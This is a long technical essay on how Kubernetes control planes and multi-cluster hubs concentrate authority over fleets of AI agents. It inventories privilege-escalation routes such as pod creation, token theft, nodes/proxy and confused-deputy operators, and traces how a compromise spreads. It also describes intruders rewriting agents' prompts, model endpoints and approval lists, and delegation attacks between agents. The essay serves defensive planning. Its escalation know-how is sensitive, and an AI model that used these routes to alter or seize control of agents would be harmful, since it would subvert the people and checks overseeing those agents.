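# Kubernetes and other orchestrators as single points of failure for AI agents running across several clouds

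## How an orchestrator runs AI agents across several clouds

An orchestrator is software that decides which machines programs run on, starts and configures the programs, and replaces them when they fail. Kubernetes is the best-known example. Google announced it in 2014 and gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, a year later. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell hosted versions, so a company can run the same software in all three clouds with mostly the same configuration files.

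AI agents are a recent addition to the programs that Kubernetes runs. An agent here means a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its replies through tools, for example by querying a database, filing a ticket or running code that the model has just written. An organisation with a few hundred of these, an agent fleet, has good reason to put them all under one orchestrator. It then describes every agent in one set of files, has one team patch them, and keeps their passwords and keys in one place. But whoever controls the orchestrator can read, alter or stop every agent under it, and when the orchestrator fails, the organisation loses its normal means of managing any of them.

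### One agent, from file to running program

A Kubernetes cluster consists of worker machines, called nodes, and a control plane that manages them. The unit of work is the pod, which is one or more containers (programs packaged with the libraries they need) that run together on one node. Namespaces sort the cluster's objects into named groups, often one per team.

Take an agent that compares supplier invoices with purchase orders. In kagent, an open-source framework for running agents on Kubernetes, its file might look like this:

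```yaml
apiVersion: kagent.dev/v1alpha2
kind: Agent
metadata:
  name: invoice-checker
  namespace: finance
spec:
  type: Declarative
  declarative:
    modelConfig: finance-model
    systemMessage: "You compare supplier invoices with purchase orders."
    tools:
    - type: McpServer
      mcpServer:
        apiGroup: kagent.dev
        kind: RemoteMCPServer
        name: finance-tools
        toolNames: [read_invoice, flag_invoice, release_payment]
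        requireApproval: [release_payment]
```

The file describes only an outcome (an agent with these properties should exist), which Kubernetes engineers call the desired state. The control plane works out the steps to reach it.

An engineer, or a program acting for one, sends the file to the API server, the front end of the control plane. The API server identifies the caller and then applies role-based access control (RBAC), the rules that determine which identity may do what to which objects. This engineer might have permission to create agents only in `finance`. An admission policy can then check the content of the request and reject it if, for example, the container image comes from an unknown source. If the request passes, the API server writes the object to etcd, a database that Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes as the backing store for all cluster data, but the agent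 is not yet running.

Controllers turn the record into running software. A controller is a loop that compares the desired state with what exists and acts on the difference. Kubernetes ships with many controllers, and kagent adds its own, which makes kagent a Kubernetes operator, a program in the cluster that manages other software automatically. The kagent controller finds the new Agent object, assembles the final system prompt and creates a Deployment, the standard object for requesting a given number of identical pods (one by default). It also creates a service account, the identity under which a program in the cluster calls the Kubernetes API. According to kagent's *API Reference*, this account takes the agent's name unless the file specifies an existing account.

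Operators need broad permissions to do all this for other programs. Alibaba Cloud describes the RBAC permissions in kagent's default installation template as extensive, and its own hosted version limits them to a single namespace. The operator can still read Secrets there, the objects in which Kubernetes stores passwords and keys.

The scheduler looks for pods that have no machine yet, such as the new one. It chooses a machine based on free processor time, memory and any placement rules, and records its choice through the API server. On that machine, a program called the kubelet reads the assignment, has the container image fetched, attaches the configuration and secrets, and starts the invoice checker's containers. The scheduler and the kubelet communicate only through the shared record. Nearly everything in Kubernetes works this way, so write access to that record is very valuable.

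The loops keep running after the agent starts. If the node fails, controllers request a replacement pod and the scheduler places it on another node. If somebody deletes the Deployment by hand, the kagent controller recreates it. Many organisations add an outer loop, GitOps, in which engineers keep the files in a Git repository (a store that records every version) and software continuously makes the clusters match it. The software reverses stray edits inside a cluster at the next comparison, but it also applies a bad edit in the repository to every cluster that follows it, without further human action.

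This self-repair is less safe for agents than for ordinary web services, which can usually restart without harm. An agent that crashes just after releasing a payment may release it again when it restarts. Fussell (2026) argues in *Kubernetes Gave AI Agents a Place to Run* that restoring an agent's environment is therefore not enough, and that agents need durable execution, software that records completed steps so that a restart does not repeat them.

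### What an agent adds to an ordinary service

A typical service on Kubernetes runs as many interchangeable copies of code written, tested and packaged in advance, a pattern that doesn't suit agents well. A post on the project's blog (Kubernetes, 2026) describes agents as single-instance programs that hold state, sit idle most of the time and often execute untrusted code. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* adds that agents have dependencies that change while they run, credentials for several separate domains, and unpredictable resource use.

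The parts of a deployed agent, and where kagent keeps each of them, are as follows.

| Part | Where it lives |
|---|---|
| Model endpoint: which language model the agent calls, and at what address | A ModelConfig object, which for some providers can override the default address |
| Key for the model | A Secret that the ModelConfig names |
| System prompt: the standing instructions | The Agent object, or a separate object it refers to; shared fragments sit in ConfigMaps (objects for non-secret settings) |
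| Tools | A list in the Agent object, with up to 20 entries and up to 50 named tools for each tool server |
| Human approval | The `requireApproval` list beside the tool names |
| Skills: packaged procedures the agent can load | Container images or Git repositories |
| Memory of earlier conversations | A searchable store; by default entries become eligible for deletion after 15 days |
| Identity in the cluster | A service account |

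Most of what determines the agent's conduct is therefore configuration rather than code in an image. In the invoice example, only one line in an object prevents the agent from making an unreviewed payment, and anyone with the right RBAC permission can edit that object. Some of these settings also apply to many agents. kagent's *Agents* documentation recommends storing safety guidelines once, in a shared ConfigMap, and including them by reference in each agent's prompt. This is sensible, but a single edit to the shared text changes the instructions of every agent that includes it, once the controller has rebuilt their prompts. A scan of container images would not detect the edit, because no image has changed.

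The number of credentials grows in the same way. The invoice checker needs a key for its model, a login for the accounting system and probably a role in the cloud that stores the invoices. It can access that cloud without a stored password through workload identity federation, in which the cluster signs an identity token and the cloud exchanges it for short-lived credentials.

Agents that write and run code also need an environment to run it in, preferably a fresh one for each session. Google and the Kubernetes community launched the Agent Sandbox project in November 2025 to provide such environments. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) called it a basic security gap that agents run unverified code, often close to critical systems and proprietary data. By November 2026, the installation instructions in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* referred to version 1.0.2.

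The project uses records and controllers, like the rest of Kubernetes. A SandboxTemplate describes the environment, and a SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of such environments started in advance. When a program needs one, it submits a SandboxClaim, and the controller assigns it an environment from the pool. This avoids waiting for a new pod, which takes about a second to start. Kubernetes developers consider that delay fine for a software update but too slow for a user waiting for an agent to resume. The isolation comes from separate software, either gVisor, which intercepts a program's calls to the operating system, or Kata Containers, which gives each pod a lightweight virtual machine.

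kagent has a sandboxed agent type too. It runs on a newer layer, Agent Substrate, which saves an idle agent to object storage and restores it on demand. Google is now donating Agent Substrate to the CNCF, according to Faye (2026), in *Google retools Kubernetes for agentic workloads*.

A sandbox shields the node and neighbouring pods from the code an agent runs, but it does not protect the agent from the control plane, which supplies the template, creates the sandbox and can delete it.

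### A hub above the clusters

A cluster normally sits inside one cloud, so a company that uses three clouds has at least three clusters, each with its own set of everything described so far. Many companies therefore add a hub above them, which is a management cluster or service that governs these member clusters.

Ramhit's *k0rdent and Archestra* describes a design for agents that combines k0rdent, an open-source hub from Mirantis, with Archestra, an open-source gateway for agents' tool calls. The article appears on Mirantis's own site and reports no measurements, so what follows is the vendor's description of how the design should behave.

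k0rdent treats whole clusters the way Kubernetes treats pods. An engineer creates a ClusterDeployment object on the hub, and controllers there call AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, obtain machines and build a cluster. Deleting the object runs the process in reverse: Mirantis documents that the member cluster goes with it. To do this the hub needs credentials for each cloud, and the k0rdent project's instructions have the engineer create a Credential object before any cluster. That object leads to a Secret on the hub, which lets developers create clusters without ever seeing the cloud account's keys. Mirantis cautions that this works only if the organisation limits access to the namespace where the secrets sit. The arrangement takes keys away from many developers and gathers them in one database.

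Software reaches the member clusters in a similar way. A tutorial from Valkey, an open-source database project, shows a k0rdent object that can deliver a program to several clusters at once. Labels on the clusters determine which ones receive it. Ramhit describes upgrading a component on every cluster by changing one version field, after which the hub detects and reverts unauthorised changes.

Archestra sits between the agents and the systems they act on. Each tool call passes through six controls: a registry of approved tool servers, an identity for the individual agent, a vault that supplies credentials without showing them to the model, a filter for dangerous tool output, a policy on spending and rates, and an audit log. In Ramhit's example, an agent has to repair a crashing payments program. Without Archestra, the agent's tool server uses one fixed credential, and the log shows a generic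 account deleting and reinstalling things. With Archestra, the agent acts under its own identity, can work only in the payments namespace, and has to consult a human after five changes.

If it works as described, this constrains an agent that misbehaves or falls for malicious text in a log file, but it is much less effective against an intruder who controls the hub. Ramhit presents Archestra and k0rdent as two control planes for two different boundaries, but Archestra itself runs on Kubernetes, and k0rdent installs and updates it. An intruder who controls the hub could roll out a version of the gateway with the checks removed, and the hub's drift correction would then reverse attempts to restore them. Mirantis also says that namespaces fully isolate member clusters from the management cluster. That can only be true of what a member can do to the hub, because the hub has to be able to create,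 change and delete members.

The examples from here on use an invented fleet of 900 agents in six clusters of 150, with two clusters each in AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. A seventh cluster, the hub, governs the other six and runs no agents itself. The reach of an identity or component (often called its blast radius) is the set of agents, clusters and cloud roles it can alter, directly or through further credentials. Counting only agents, the control plane of one member cluster has a reach of 150. An outage of one entire cloud would take away 300 agents. The hub has a reach of 900, and spreading the clusters over three clouds does not reduce it.

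### Two meanings of "single point of failure"

In reliability engineering, a "single point of failure" is a part whose outage stops the whole system, while in security the phrase usually means a part that gives an attacker control of everything once compromised. A control plane can be both, and redundancy, the standard remedy for outages, does not protect against compromise.

That remedy is replication, and etcd is a good place to see how it works. Production clusters commonly run three copies of etcd on three machines. The copies follow a protocol named Raft, under which a change counts as final once a majority, here two of the three, has stored it. One machine can fail and the database carries on. Suppose each machine is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. The database stops accepting changes only when at least two are down together, and for an unavailability p the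 probability of that is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which for p = 0.01 comes to about 0.03%, against 1% for a single machine. Independence matters a great deal to this result. A faulty update that reaches all three machines at once is a common-cause failure, one event that defeats several supposedly separate parts, and then three copies are no better than one.

Suppose an attacker uses the stolen credentials of an engineer who may edit agents in `finance` to remove `release_payment` from the approval list. The API server accepts the identity as valid and submits the change, which becomes final once two of the three copies of etcd have stored it. The third copy then follows. Raft handles machines that crash or lose contact, but it doesn't check whether a properly submitted change is a good idea, so it replicates a malicious change like any other. The controllers then update the running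 agent to match, and they will undo any repair that somebody makes to the pod alone. GitOps would reverse the edit if the attacker had changed only the cluster, but it would spread an edit made in the repository.

Replication slightly increases the risk of theft. Each copy of etcd holds the whole database, including the Secrets, which are readable unless the API server encrypts them before storage. If an intruder has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each machine, the chance of getting into at least one of three is 1 − 0.99³, or nearly 3%. Running the 900-agent fleet's hub as three replicas in three clouds would keep it available through the loss of any one cloud, but a single stolen administrator credential would still give access to all 900 agents.

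Protecting the hub against intruders can also block legitimate changes. Suppose the hub accepted a change only with signatures from two separate systems. An intruder would have to capture both, and if each capture had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of capturing both would be 0.01%. But an outage of either system would block every change, including urgent ones. If each system were down 1% of the time, the hub would be unable to accept changes almost 2% of the time.

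## Listing the authority the orchestration layer holds over agents

The hub can reach all 900 agents in the example fleet. Someone who can approve changes to the Git repository that every cluster follows may also be able to reach them all, as may the administrator of the cloud account in which the hub runs. Neither person appears in a list of Kubernetes users, so an inventory of the layer's authority has to cover every identity that can write to a control plane, by any route, and record which agents, secrets and cloud roles each one can alter.

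### What write access can do to an agent

Someone who can edit the invoice checker's objects, but has no access to the model or the accounting system, can replace the container image and run their own code with the agent's identity and keys. An edit to the system prompt is harder to notice. One added sentence could make the agent treat a certain supplier's invoices as already checked, and the model would be following its instructions correctly.

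The model endpoint is also a setting. An intruder who points it at their own server receives every prompt, including invoices, and usually the model key, because the agent sends the key with each request. That server's replies then determine which tools the agent calls, and the intruder can also give the agent more tools.

The orchestration layer also controls agents' network access and credentials. NetworkPolicy objects restrict the addresses a pod may contact. Someone with edit access can loosen a policy, which lets data out, or tighten it enough to cut the agent off from the service that records its actions. They can also attach a service account with a wider cloud role, or change a Secret so that the agent logs in to a different system.

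None of these edits depends on a flaw in the model. They leave the model unchanged, so its developer could rerun every safety test and get the same results.

### Permissions that amount to administration

It is easy to list who holds `cluster-admin`, Kubernetes' built-in role for full control, but that list is too short because some lesser permissions let their holders obtain rights that nobody meant to grant. RBAC builds permissions out of verbs (such as get, list, create and patch) and types of object. A binding then grants a set of permissions to users, groups or service accounts, in one namespace or across the cluster. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* says that permissions are purely additive and that there are no deny rules. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* sets out the main combinations of verb and type that let holders gain unintended rights.

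| Permission | What the holder gains |
|---|---|
| Create pods, or objects that create pods | Secrets and settings that pods in the namespace can mount, and the API access of every service account there |
| Get, list or watch Secrets | The contents of those Secrets (a plain list includes them in full) |
| Create `serviceaccounts/token` | Working tokens for existing service accounts |
| Impersonate | The rights of whichever users the permission covers |
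| Bind or escalate | Roles with more rights than the holder has |
| Request and approve client certificates | A login under any name, including those of Kubernetes' own components |
| Configure admission webhooks (outside programs that the API server consults about changes) | A view of any object on its way into the cluster, and with some webhooks the power to alter it |
| Get `nodes/proxy` | Command execution in every pod on the nodes concerned |
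| Create PersistentVolumes (storage for pods) | A route to a node's own file system, and from there to other containers' data |

Creating pods is the most ordinary permission in the table. Anyone who deploys agents needs it in some form, and the built-in `edit` role includes it. Holders of `edit` cannot view or change roles, but they can run a pod as any service account in the namespace and so use that account's rights. If the namespace also contains an operator with cluster-wide rights, anyone who can deploy an agent there can effectively control the cluster. Kubernetes guidance is to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to put resources that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces.

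An agent framework can in effect let someone create pods without giving them that permission directly. When someone creates a kagent Agent object, the controller uses its own rights to create a pod that runs under whatever service account the file names. Someone who may only create Agent objects can therefore probably still run an agent under another account in the namespace, and a search for users with permission to create pods would not find them. It can also be unclear who may create Agent objects. Kubernetes adds the rules of any cluster-wide role that carries a certain label to the built-in `edit` and `admin` roles, so installing an operator can give every existing holder of `edit` a new power without a new binding.

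The security researcher Graham Helton reported in November 2025 that the "get" permission on `nodes/proxy`, which would normally allow only reading, was enough to run commands in pods, according to IT-Connect's *Kubernetes refuse de patcher cette faille de type RCE*. He found the permission in 69 Helm charts, which are installation packages for Kubernetes, including those for the monitoring products Prometheus, Datadog and Grafana. The Kubernetes security team replied on 23 January 2026 that the behaviour was intended and would not receive a CVE number, the identifier for a publicly catalogued vulnerability. Five days later the project strengthened the warning in its documentation, which now says that the permission is not read-only and that using it bypasses audit logging and admission control.

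Members of the `system:masters` group bypass RBAC. The API server's source code gives them unrestricted rights, so, as Aqua Security points out, they keep full access even after every role in the cluster has been deleted. Removing bindings doesn't affect them either. Some organisations have the API server refer authorisation decisions to an outside service, but it never refers requests from this group. The exemption lets an administrator repair a cluster whose access rules are broken, but anyone who steals that administrator's credential gets the same access. Kubernetes takes group membership from the login system, for example from a name in a client certificate, and keeps no list of members in the cluster, so an auditor has to look for them among the issued certificates.

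### The inventory, step by step

With these permissions in mind, the work goes as follows.

1. List the control planes, including the hub's.
2. Export the roles and bindings from each one. Mark every user, group and service account that can change anything or that holds a permission from the table above.
3. Add the writers that RBAC does not list: holders of `system:masters` certificates, people who can merge changes into the GitOps repository, cloud administrators who can grant themselves access to a hosted cluster, and anyone who can reach etcd or its backups.
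4. For each identity, record the agents, secrets and cloud roles that it can alter with its own permissions.
5. Follow the credentials and accounts that the identity can obtain, and the objects it can edit that some controller or hub will act on. Add the reach of each new identity found this way, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

Step 2 includes the built-in groups. `system:authenticated` covers everyone who can log in, and `system:unauthenticated` covers anyone who can reach the API server over the network. In *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) searched the bindings of more than 65,000 clusters for dangerous permissions granted to these two groups or the anonymous user. Each such binding adds a row to the inventory, and that one row may represent thousands of people.

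Step 5 can be put as a formula. If D(i) is what identity i can alter by itself, its reach is

R(i) = D(i) ∪ R(j₁) ∪ R(j₂) ∪ …,

where the j's are all the identities whose authority i can obtain. Most tools calculate D and stop. IBM's *Bloodhound-Kube* describes the gap: standard queries show which users may perform an action or which roles contain wildcards, but not where an intruder could go next from a captured pod. IBM's tool draws identities, pods, secrets and roles as a graph so that an analyst can search for whole paths.

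For the example inventory, suppose each member cluster has 15 namespaces, each with ten agents, 20 secrets and one cloud role shared by the agents. The hub runs in AWS. One cluster has a metrics collector that can read every Secret there, and one of those Secrets contains a long-lived administrator token for the cluster. The secrets and cloud roles counted below are only those that belong to agents and are within reach after step 5.

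| Identity | Agents, by its own permissions | Agents, after step 5 | Secrets | Cloud roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker's service account | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Engineer with `edit` in `finance` | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Metrics collector in one cluster | 0 | 150 | 300 | 15 |
| kagent operator in one cluster | 150 | 150 | 300 | 15 |
| Deployment tool with `cluster-admin` in one cluster | 150 | 150 | 300 | 15 |
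| Holder of a `system:masters` certificate for one cluster | 150 | 150 | 300 | 15 |
| Person who can merge to the GitOps repository | 0 | 900 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Administrator of the AWS account | 0 | 900 | 1,800 | 90 |
| Hub administrator | 0 | 900 | 1,800 | 90 |

All three identities that can reach the whole fleet have a zero in the first column, so even a careful audit of RBAC in the six member clusters would miss them. The AWS administrator can take over the hub, and software in every cluster applies changes made by the person with merge rights. The metrics collector can reach 150 agents instead of none because of one forgotten token.

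### How much authority operators hold

The kagent operator's row is typical of its kind. RBAC Atlas (2026), an automatic scan of the permissions that open-source Kubernetes projects request, flagged at least one critical risk in 171 of 257 projects, or about 84% of the 203 that request any permissions. The scanner attaches the "critical" label to certain permissions. The label reflects how much an intruder would gain by capturing the program, but not how easy the capture would be.

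An intruder can exploit some operators' rights without capturing the operator or its credentials. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a user confined to one namespace asks an operator for something outside it. The user creates an object in their own namespace, which Kubernetes allows, and the operator acts on it with its own, wider rights. If the object can name a Secret in another namespace, and the operator fetches that Secret without checking whether the user could have read it, the user has crossed the namespace boundary without breaking any RBAC rule. In a second variant, the operator creates something cluster-wide at the user's request, such as a binding that gives the user's service account rights over the whole cluster. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

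The researchers searched GitHub for operators written in Go, dropped those that would not compile, and analysed the remaining 2,268 with CodeQL, a tool that traces how data moves through source code. They flagged an operator if a value from a user's object could determine the namespace of another object or could influence a cluster-wide object. They flagged 14% of the sample, of which 143 operators had only the cross-namespace problem, 122 had only the cluster-wide problem and 52 had both. In 97 operators the flaw would allow reading Secrets, and in 33 it would allow creating cluster-wide role bindings.

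"Flagged" means that the path exists in the code, whether or not anyone has used it. A GitHub search also collects student projects and abandoned experiments, so the 14% is a poor estimate of the share of flawed operators in a production cluster. But professional projects have the problem too. By the time Chen and colleagues presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2026, they had eight confirmed vulnerabilities in operators from Google, Red Hat, NVIDIA, Grafana, Kong and Metal3.

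The operator needs its permissions for legitimate work, so cutting them does not fix this flaw. Chen and colleagues tested a check at admission. It identifies the resource a new object refers to, uses the API server to determine whether the object's author may access that resource directly, and rejects the object if not. The check blocked every malicious request in their tests of the confirmed cases and added about 4 milliseconds to requests that had taken 98 milliseconds. Where no such check exists, the inventory should list everyone who can create an operator's objects as having some of the operator's access, and in the worst case all of it.

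Excess permissions are the more familiar problem. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) introduced OperTraitor, an open-source tool that uses a language model to compare an operator's documented purpose with the permissions it receives. The tool examines operators installed in a cluster and those in OperatorHub, a public catalogue, where Yakim found abandoned components with far more access than they needed. Yakim works for Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that address the risks it describes. The comparison also depends on how well the language model understands the documentation, so a high risk score is only a reason to examine the operator.

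IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) confirmed a problem that Yakim reported in Prometurbo, a component that passes performance metrics to IBM's Turbonomic software, as CVE-2026-6389. Versions 8.16.0 to 8.17.6 had excessive cluster-wide permissions, including unrestricted read access to all secrets. IBM rated the severity at 8.8 out of 10 and offered no workaround other than upgrading to version 8.18.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-6389 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats IBM's description without adding its own score. An intruder would first have to compromise the component or its service account, but might then be able to take over the cluster, which is the jump from 0 to 150 agents in the inventory.

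Yakim also found that developers often grant operators wildcard permissions, which cover every verb or every type of object, to make installation go smoothly. The Kubernetes project warns that a wildcard also covers types that do not exist yet. A storage operator given access to "everything" in 2023 would therefore have gained the right to rewrite system prompts when somebody later installed an agent framework, without anyone having to approve it.

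### Deployment tools and hubs

Deployment tools need wide permissions because they install whatever the customer gives them. Harness, which sells deployment software, has customers run a program called a delegate inside the cluster to carry out its work. Harness' *Kubernetes cluster connector settings reference* explains that the supplied configuration gives the delegate `cluster-admin` "because that ensures anything could be applied".

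The same reference says a narrower account is enough for deployments. It must be able to list, get, create, watch and delete the relevant types of object in the target namespace, which means at least pods, Deployments, Secrets, ConfigMaps and events. In the example, this would reduce the tool's reach from 150 agents to ten, though the tool would still be the effective administrator of that namespace because it could create pods and read Secrets there. But Harness recommends connecting to the cluster with the delegate's own identity where possible, and it requires `cluster-admin` for that method, so a customer who follows the recommendation grants the wider access.

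Intruders have used this kind of account. *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* (van Klinken, 2026), a trade-press summary of Unit 42's research, reports that a North Korean group broke into a cryptocurrency exchange in mid-2025 through a developer's workstation. The group used the developer's session to start a pod in the production cluster, and through the pod it obtained the token of an account that the deployment system used. That account could read secrets and alter programs in several namespaces. The group then moved on to the financial systems and stole millions. It exploited the trust relation in the top row of the permissions table, which lets anyone who can create a pod use an account's permissions.

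The corresponding problem on a hub is worse because objects on the hub can change other clusters. Red Hat sells a hub for managing many clusters, which includes a component called search-v2-operator that supports searching across them. Averlon's *CVE-2026-70496* describes the component's role as equivalent to cluster administrator, although searching would seem to need only read access. The role can impersonate others, write RBAC rules, approve certificate requests and manage ManifestWork objects, and the flaw is rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. Any one of the first three powers can be enough to take over the hub cluster. The fourth extends to member clusters, because a ManifestWork lists objects that should exist in a member cluster, and software there fetches the list and applies it. An operator with this role on the example's hub would therefore belong in the inventory next to the hub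 administrator, with authority over up to 900 agents, depending on what the software in each member cluster may apply.

### Accounts that several agents share

A team in a hurry may well name the same service account in all ten of its agents' files. Because RBAC permissions can only grant access, not deny it, the shared account needs every permission that any of the ten agents needs, and each agent receives them all. In the example, an attacker who captures one finance agent with its own account gets two secrets. If the ten agents share an account that can read everything they use, an attacker who captures the weakest of them gets 20. The audit log also becomes less useful, because it records the same name whichever agent acted.

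In the example, the ten agents in each namespace already share a cloud role, which has the same effect at the cloud level. Separate service accounts in the cluster don't help much if the cloud gives them all the same permissions.

Sharing an account also removes an obstacle for attackers. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes delegation attacks that manipulate a more privileged agent into acting on behalf of a less privileged one. If the two agents share an account, an attacker who controls the weaker one doesn't need that manipulation, because the weaker agent can perform the action itself.

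The study covers far more than accounts. It used a generative AI system to propose about 1,700 threats to multi-agent systems, which an expert in such systems then reviewed. It grouped the risks into 193 items across nine categories, one of which is identity and provenance, and scored 16 security frameworks against the list. The framework from the OWASP Agentic Security Initiative, an open industry project, scored highest, with 65.3% coverage overall. The paper also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless it measures coverage in two ways. Because the list began with a language model's suggestions, it shows what could go wrong but not how often it does. The results are still a reason not to assume that an organisation which follows a published framework has dealt with shared identities.

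### Which benefits of central authority need write access

Some of this concentration is worth accepting. The only fix for Prometurbo was a new version from IBM, which an organisation with one deployment system could install in six clusters in an afternoon, while one with six separate arrangements would first have to find out which clusters run the component. A central team can also keep one audit trail and one set of rules, and it is more likely to include somebody who understands the `nodes/proxy` permission.

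Putting all six clusters under one administrator credential raises the chance of losing every agent at once, even if the expected loss stays the same. Suppose each cluster runs 150 agents and has its own credential, with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year. The expected loss is 6 × 0.01 × 150 = 9 agents. One central credential with the same 1% chance also gives 0.01 × 900 = 9. With separate credentials, there is a 5.9% chance of losing at least one cluster but almost no chance of losing all six, while the central credential carries a 1% chance of losing all six. If the central team halves the chance of theft, the expected loss falls to 4.5 agents, which is lower than with separate credentials. An organisation that could survive losing 150 agents but not 900 might still prefer separate credentials.

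It may not have to choose, because the benefits do not all require the same access. A single audit trail needs no write access to agents at all. Each cluster can send its log to a central store, and the store is more useful as evidence if the hub's administrators cannot edit it. (It will still be incomplete wherever someone holds `nodes/proxy`.)

A central team can write policy rules once and have each cluster's API server enforce them. This requires only the power to refuse changes, not to make them, but the programs that enforce such rules often have much wider rights. Kyverno, a popular policy engine for Kubernetes, works across the whole cluster with high privileges. Cohen's *How a URL Parser Differential Broke Kyverno’s Namespace Isolation* showed that a user confined to one namespace could write a policy that made Kyverno read data from other namespaces on the user's behalf. This flaw,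 another confused deputy, was rated 10.0 out of 10 for severity. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.19.2, but Akamai, Cohen's employer, saw vulnerable copies in 4% of the enterprise networks it monitors. A policy engine therefore needs its own row in the inventory, alongside the programs it restricts.

Patching access is hard to restrict because patching requires changes to every agent, but a patching tool still needs less access than it is usually given. It has to replace images with newer versions from a known source, and it does not need to change prompts, model endpoints or approval lists. RBAC cannot enforce that limit within a single object, because an account that may update a Deployment may update any part of it, including the service account under which the agent runs. An admission policy can compare the old object with the new one and reject a change to anything except the image.

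## Tracing how a compromise spreads to other clusters and clouds

Each row in the inventory shows how much an identity can reach. To reduce that reach, a designer also needs to know the steps in the route, because removing any one of them closes it.

### Drawing the map

A graph can show how a compromise spreads. Each system is a point: agent pods, nodes, clusters, the hub, cloud accounts and roles, Git repositories, and image registries. An arrow runs from A to B if A holds a credential for B or if B accepts instructions from A. Either way, the arrow shows the direction of control. Arrows for accepted instructions are easier to miss because there is no credential for a scanner to find. For example, clusters apply whatever a Git repository contains, even though the repository holds no credential for them.

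An analyst can label each arrow with the condition that must hold for an intruder to use it, such as "this token may create pods". It is safer to assume that an unchecked condition holds. The analyst then picks a starting point, supposes that an intruder controls it, and follows every usable arrow until no new points turn up. This gives the same answer as the formula for R(i), but also shows the path.

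In the example fleet, the design itself requires these arrows:

```
Git repository      ->  hub and all six member clusters
each cloud account  ->  the clusters in it (in AWS, also the hub)
hub                 ->  all six member clusters
member cluster      ->  its 150 agents and their 15 cloud roles
agent pod           ->  its two secrets and one cloud role
```

An intruder in the invoice checker's pod controls that one agent. An arrow leads from the pod to a cloud role, and if the role can only read invoices, the trace stops there. But if the pod runs in AWS and its role has permission to manage the AWS account that contains the hub, the trace continues to the account, the hub and all six clusters, which run 900 agents. Four different teams may own those links, and each link might look reasonable to its owner.

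The table gives the counts for four starting points, assuming that each member cluster has 15 nodes with ten agents on each.

| Starting point | Agents reached by the required arrows | What would raise the count |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker's pod | 1 | 10 with control of the node; 150 if a program on that node can administer the cluster; 900 if the cluster can alter the hub |
| One member cluster | 150 | 900 if it can alter the hub or all the other members |
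| Hub | 900 | Already the whole fleet |
| Git repository | 900 | Already the whole fleet |

### From a pod to its node and cluster

By default, Kubernetes places a service account token in every pod, and the API server accepts that token from anyone who presents it. An intruder who runs code in the pod therefore has the account's permissions. If those include creating pods or reading Secrets, the intruder can probably take over the namespace, and perhaps the cluster.

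An intruder can also gain wider permissions by taking control of a node, since ordinary containers share the node's operating system kernel and some pods have settings that give them control of the node itself. The intruder can then use the token of every pod on that node, so the damage depends on which pods run there. Unless placement rules prevent it, an agent may share a node with the kagent operator, whose permissions reach all 150 agents in the cluster. With 15 evenly loaded nodes, one agent in 15 shares a node with the operator. Gatica (2024) recorded a related flaw in Submariner, open-source software that links the networks of several clusters. Submariner had unnecessary RBAC permissions that could help an intruder spread from a captured node.

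*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 29 May 2026 that began with a known flaw in marimo, a program for running Python notebooks. The intruder then gained further access in two ways. The notebook's container had access to the node's Docker socket, which receives commands for the Docker container software, and this gave the intruder full control of the node. The intruder could also use the pod's token to list Secrets, which included database passwords, AWS keys and an OpenAI API key.

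Clark, who heads threat research at the security vendor Sysdig, says all the cluster's Secrets were stolen, but the script he reproduces reads only one namespace. Keeping the Docker socket out of the container and denying the token access to Secrets would have closed these routes.

It is hard to tell how common this is. Unit 42 reports that attackers' operations against Kubernetes, including token theft, rose 282% in a year, based on a count of alerts that went from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. But 275,210 of the 2025 alerts came in December, which Unit 42 attributes to React2Shell, a flaw in React's server software for web applications that attackers began to exploit that month. Without December in either year, the rise is 70%. Fifty customers also account for nearly 98% of the 2025 alerts, so a few of them could change the total substantially.

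Unit 42 also reported that 22% of cloud environments showed suspicious activity related to potential token theft in 2025. Neither figure counts confirmed thefts or shows how many intruders got beyond the first cluster.

### From the hub to its members

A hub that pushes changes to member clusters needs a credential for each one. Argo CD, a widely used GitOps program, keeps these credentials in Secrets on the hub. According to Argo CD's *Declarative Setup*, each Secret contains the address of a member cluster's API server and the means of logging in, which can be just a token. The token usually belongs to a powerful account. In KodeKloud's course notes, when an engineer registers a cluster from the command line, Argo CD prints a warning that it is about to create a highly privileged service account there.

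This route works only if the intruder can read the hub's Secrets, the tokens are still valid, and the members' API servers accept connections from the intruder's location. An engineer can limit Argo CD to certain namespaces in a member, but that setting doesn't restrict the token. Once an intruder has copied the token, only the member's own RBAC rules limit its use.

For members in AWS, the Secret can contain the name of a cloud role instead of a token. Argo CD's pods then get temporary credentials for a management role, which is allowed to assume each member's role. An intruder can no longer get access by reading the Secret, but can still get it by running a pod under Argo CD's service account. The map should therefore include anyone who can create pods in Argo CD's namespace, with an arrow to every member.

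Network isolation doesn't necessarily remove the connection either. AWS's managed version of Argo CD connects to fully private clusters without any network set-up by the customer, so a map drawn from the company's network diagram would not show the connection.

With some hubs, a program in each member cluster fetches instructions from the hub, as with Red Hat's ManifestWork objects, so the hub stores no credentials for its members. An intruder who can only read the hub's database finds no logins there, but one who can write to it can still make changes in all six clusters, within the permissions of the program that carries out the instructions.

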